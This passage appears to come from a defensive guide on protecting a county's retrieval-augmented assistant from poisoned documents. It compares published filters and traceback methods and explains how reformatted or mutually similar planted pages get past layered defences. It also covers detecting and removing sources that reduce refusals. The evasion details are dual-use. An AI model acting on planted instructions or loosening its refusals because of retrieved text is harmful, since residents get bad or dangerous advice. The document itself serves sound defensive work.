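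Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *GRADA*, rely on a different pattern. A planted document often resembles the question more than it resembles genuine documents on the subject. Their software retrieves ten passages and calculates the strength of the link between each pair. In the most effective version, passages *i* and *j* lose strength for resembling the question *q*:

$$w_{ij}=\max\big(\text{sim}(i,j)-\alpha\,[\text{sim}(i,q)+\text{sim}(j,q)],\,0\big)$$

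The software then raises the scores of well-connected passages, much as Google's original PageRank method did for web pages, and keeps the top five. Suppose α is 0.3 and two county pages have a similarity of 0.80 to each other and 0.70 to the question. The link between them has a strength of 0.80 − 0.3 × (0.70 + 0.70) = 0.38. A planted page with a similarity of 0.95 to the question and 0.50 to each county page has links to them with a strength of 0.50 − 0.3 × (0.95 + 0.70) = 0.005, so it falls to the bottom of the ranking.

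This version reduced the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* on Wikipedia questions from 55.7% to 3% with one planted document and GPT-3.5-Turbo. A simpler version without the penalty reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 98% to 2%. The method needs genuine passages to outnumber planted ones, so Zheng and colleagues retrieve at least twice as many passages as they plan to keep.

The two filters can make opposite mistakes. TrustRAG may discard three counties' guides to the same statute because they are nearly identical, while GRADA may rank several planted pages higher because they resemble each other.

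Accurate but one-sided articles may pass both filters. A critical article about the shared-household rule uses much the same vocabulary as the county's page, so in the example above it could easily have the same link strength of 0.38. Yang and colleagues compared each of their added documents with its closest match among the others. The typical similarity was 0.80, against 0.77 for human-written documents, and none of the added documents were near-duplicates. They did not run either filter on the added documents, but with so small a difference and no near-duplicates, a filter would have little to detect.

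### Why several layers can fail together

Combining defences seems safer than choosing one. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-layer system and reports what its subtitle calls "one blind spot". First, an entry screen rejects suspicious documents. A trust ranking then scores the remaining passages by source, agreement with one another and relevance. Finally, three models from different companies answer the question, and at least two have to agree.

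The system reduced the success rate of the standard *PoisonedRAG* documents on Wikipedia questions from 79% to 1%. Almost all of the reduction came from one rule in the entry screen that detected the documents' formatting. When the researchers changed the formatting but kept the false claims, all 500 documents passed the screen.

| Questions | Reformatted documents, no defence | Reformatted documents, all three layers |
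|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia, combining facts) | 86% | 85% |

The trust ranking failed because it scored passages higher for sharing words with the rest of the set, and planted passages about one false claim share many words. On Natural Questions, planted passages began to look more consistent than genuine ones once they made up about 21% of the retrieved text, well below the 50% the researchers had expected. The threshold was 25% in a second collection and 56% in a third, so an operator would have to measure it for its own corpus. The ranking failed even though the researchers had given it an unrealistic advantage by labelling the planted documents as coming from a poisoned source.

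The panel failed because all three models read the same passages. When every passage was planted, the panel's average agreement was 0.96 and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. RobustRAG's separate answers are more independent than the panel's, even though they all come from one model.

The full system did worse than no defence on the Natural Questions set. A cautious conclusion is that its later layers gave no protection, yet used up to six model calls per question. Mohanty and colleagues suggest that the system did worse because, after a disagreement, it dropped the least trusted passage, which was often a genuine one. Their counts from a separate test with fixed mixtures don't fit this explanation well. The system dropped a genuine passage on 11 of 100 questions when nothing was planted, but on none when at least three of the five passages were planted. An operator with several layers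 should test each one with the others switched off, and choose layers that use different evidence, such as who controls a source and what its passages say.

### Marking outside text and checking answers

The operator can also mark where outside text begins and ends, and remind the model not to follow instructions inside it. This adds almost no overhead and supports the developers' own rules on untrusted text. But it targets instructions, and a campaign article doesn't contain any. In the 2025 poisoning benchmark, methods that changed how the model handled passages stopped most planted instructions but far fewer false claims. Xu and colleagues add that such measures act only after the text has reached the model, so they don't keep poisoned documents out of the corpus.

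Output screening checks the finished answer before the resident sees it. A classifier can flag answers that help with fraud, contain unexpected links or make claims without a source. When harmful answers are rare, false alarms are a serious problem because they can outnumber correct flags. Suppose residents ask 50,000 questions a year and the assistant wrongly helps with 20 harmful requests. A screen that catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 16 harmful answers and about 500 harmless ones. The county could regenerate flagged answers without the outside corpus instead of blocking them all, and have a person compare the two versions when they differ.

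Screening can't detect a change in the assistant's position from one answer, because a single answer that criticises the rule may be reasonable. The county has to track the average position over many answers. It can also stop the assistant from saving memories, sending messages or changing records solely because of instructions in an outside document. This limits how far a bad document's effects can spread, though it doesn't improve the current answer.

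### Confirming a shift and finding its source

Suppose the county's assistant now searches eight sources, and a scheduled test shows that it refuses 344 of 400 requests for help with hiding a lodger, down from 380 at the last review. The county first repeats the test to rule out noise and runs it with the frozen original corpus to rule out a model update. If the answers could cause serious harm, the county switches off all outside sources during the investigation. It also saves a sealed copy of the current index, because deleting documents too early would destroy evidence.

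Next, it reruns the 400 requests with one source left out at a time.

| Source left out | Refusals | Change from 344 |
|---|---|---|
| County rulebook | 338 | −6 |
| Northern neighbour | 345 | +1 |
| Southern neighbour | 343 | −1 |
| Housing charity | 346 | +2 |
| National advice service | 347 | +3 |
| Landlords' association | 360 | +16 |
| Tenants' group | 345 | +1 |
| Legal publisher | 342 | −2 |

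If each change has a standard error of about 5 requests, only the landlords' association has a clear effect, even after Holm's adjustment for eight tests. But leaving it out restores only 16 of the 36 lost refusals. With the association still left out, the county removes each of the other seven sources in turn. Refusals rise from 360 to 361 without the charity and to 362 without the tenants' group, and none of the other five sources makes a clear difference either.

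The logs explain why. The charity and the tenants' group both publish the same guide to living with a lodger. When the county leaves out one copy, the retriever passes on the other, so each source masks the other's effect. Leaving out both raises refusals from 360 to 378, a gain of 18. The part of this gain that appears only when both are missing is:

$$18-1-2=15$$

Seven sources make 21 pairs, and testing them all would take 8,400 answers. Checking the logs for shared text takes less work. Another option is to start with the county's rulebook alone and add each of the other sources separately. This would show the guide's effect twice, but it would miss a shift that occurs only when two of the added sources are present together.

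The effects of two sources can also cancel out. If one lowers refusals by 15 and another raises them by 15, the total won't change and nobody will investigate. Leaving out sources one at a time would reveal both effects, so the county should do it at scheduled reviews even when the totals look normal.

### Tracing the documents responsible

The landlords' association may have thousands of useful pages, so the county needs to find the few harmful ones. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. The system retrieves the top five texts and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that do, retrieves replacements, and repeats until it has five that don't.

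In tests with three attacks on three collections, the system correctly classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts. It missed at most 3.2% of planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of genuine ones. Asking the answering model which texts it had used was simpler but missed 17% to 33% of planted false claims. After removing the flagged texts, the operator asks the original question again. If the wrong answer remains, the researchers conclude that an attack did not cause it.

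RAGForensics handles only attacks that aim at a particular answer, and someone has to report that answer. A resident who got help with hiding a lodger is unlikely to complain. The page that led to the answer may also contain none of the harmful advice, because relevant text can prompt a model to use what it already knows. When retrieved pages change the assistant's position, too many pages can look responsible. If the reported answer is that a rule is unfair, every honest article criticising the rule pushes the assistant towards that answer.

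The county can trace these shifts by removing documents and rerunning the affected requests. Suppose the logs show that 12 of the association's pages reached the prompt on those requests. Staff remove six and rerun the requests. If refusals recover, they restore three of the six and test again. If a single page is responsible, staff will find it in about four rounds. If either of two pages can cause the shift alone, removing half may change nothing, and staff will have to remove all 12 and add them back one at a time.

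### Removing the content and its copies

The county can then delete the harmful pages or restore an earlier version of the index. Deletion keeps everything else up to date but misses any harmful page the investigation overlooked. Restoring an earlier index is faster, but it removes every later change. Staff then have to check the good changes, such as a corrected appeal deadline, and add them back. They also need a version from before the harmful page arrived, which may be much earlier than the first bad answer. The county can't restore a federated partner's live collection, so it can only disconnect that source or block particular pages until the partner corrects them.

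Copies of harmful content have to be removed separately. Some systems cache answers to common questions to save time, and Mohanty and colleagues point out that a poisoned answer stays in the cache after its source is removed. The county clears the affected answers, rebuilds any summaries that used the harmful pages, and deletes memories that came from them. If a memory doesn't record its source, the county has to inspect or delete everything the assistant saved while the page was in the index. Deleting everything may also erase useful notes, such as a resident's preferred language. Staff should also check help pages that the assistant drafted during that period.

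The county then reruns the full probe set with new questions, once with memory off and once with copies of the cleaned memories. Removing a source may not improve the answers, since blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches brought no measurable improvement. The retest should also cover other norms, because deleting the lodger guide may leave the assistant unable to answer harmless questions about lodgers.

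Finally, the county tells the owner of each removed page what it found and warns other organisations that use the same source. The county can use the logs to identify residents who received affected answers, and it should contact those who may have acted on bad advice.

### Which control addresses which shift

Controls are weakest against retrieved content that makes an assistant refuse fewer harmful requests. The experiments on balancing, separate answers and filters measured positions, false claims or planted instructions, not whether the assistant still refused harmful requests. Separating the page fetch from the user's request does target refusals, but it helped some models and made at least one worse. To preserve refusals, operators therefore depend mainly on testing documents before admitting them, screening answers and removing documents that cause trouble.

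| Control | Change in refusals | Change in position | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places for each side | Untested; balanced passages on a harmful topic could still weaken refusals | Strong on contested questions if both sides are present and correctly labelled | Little help, since any selected passage can contain a command |
| Separate answers (RobustRAG) | Untested | Weak, because the answer tends to follow the majority of passages | Strong if few of the retrieved passages are bad |
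| Grouping and graph filters (TrustRAG, GRADA) | Untested | Likely to miss accurate one-sided text | Strong in tests with one planted document |
| Marking outside text as untrusted | Little help unless the document contains a command | Little help, since arguments are not commands | Directly relevant, but not a complete defence |
| Screening answers | Can catch clearly harmful help, with many false alarms | Needs averages over many answers | Can catch visible effects, such as an unexpected link |
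| Leaving out sources, tracing and removal | Works for any shift the probe set can detect, but only after it has occurred | The same, although someone must judge whether the new arguments justify the change | Removes the source, but the operator must also clear memories and caches |
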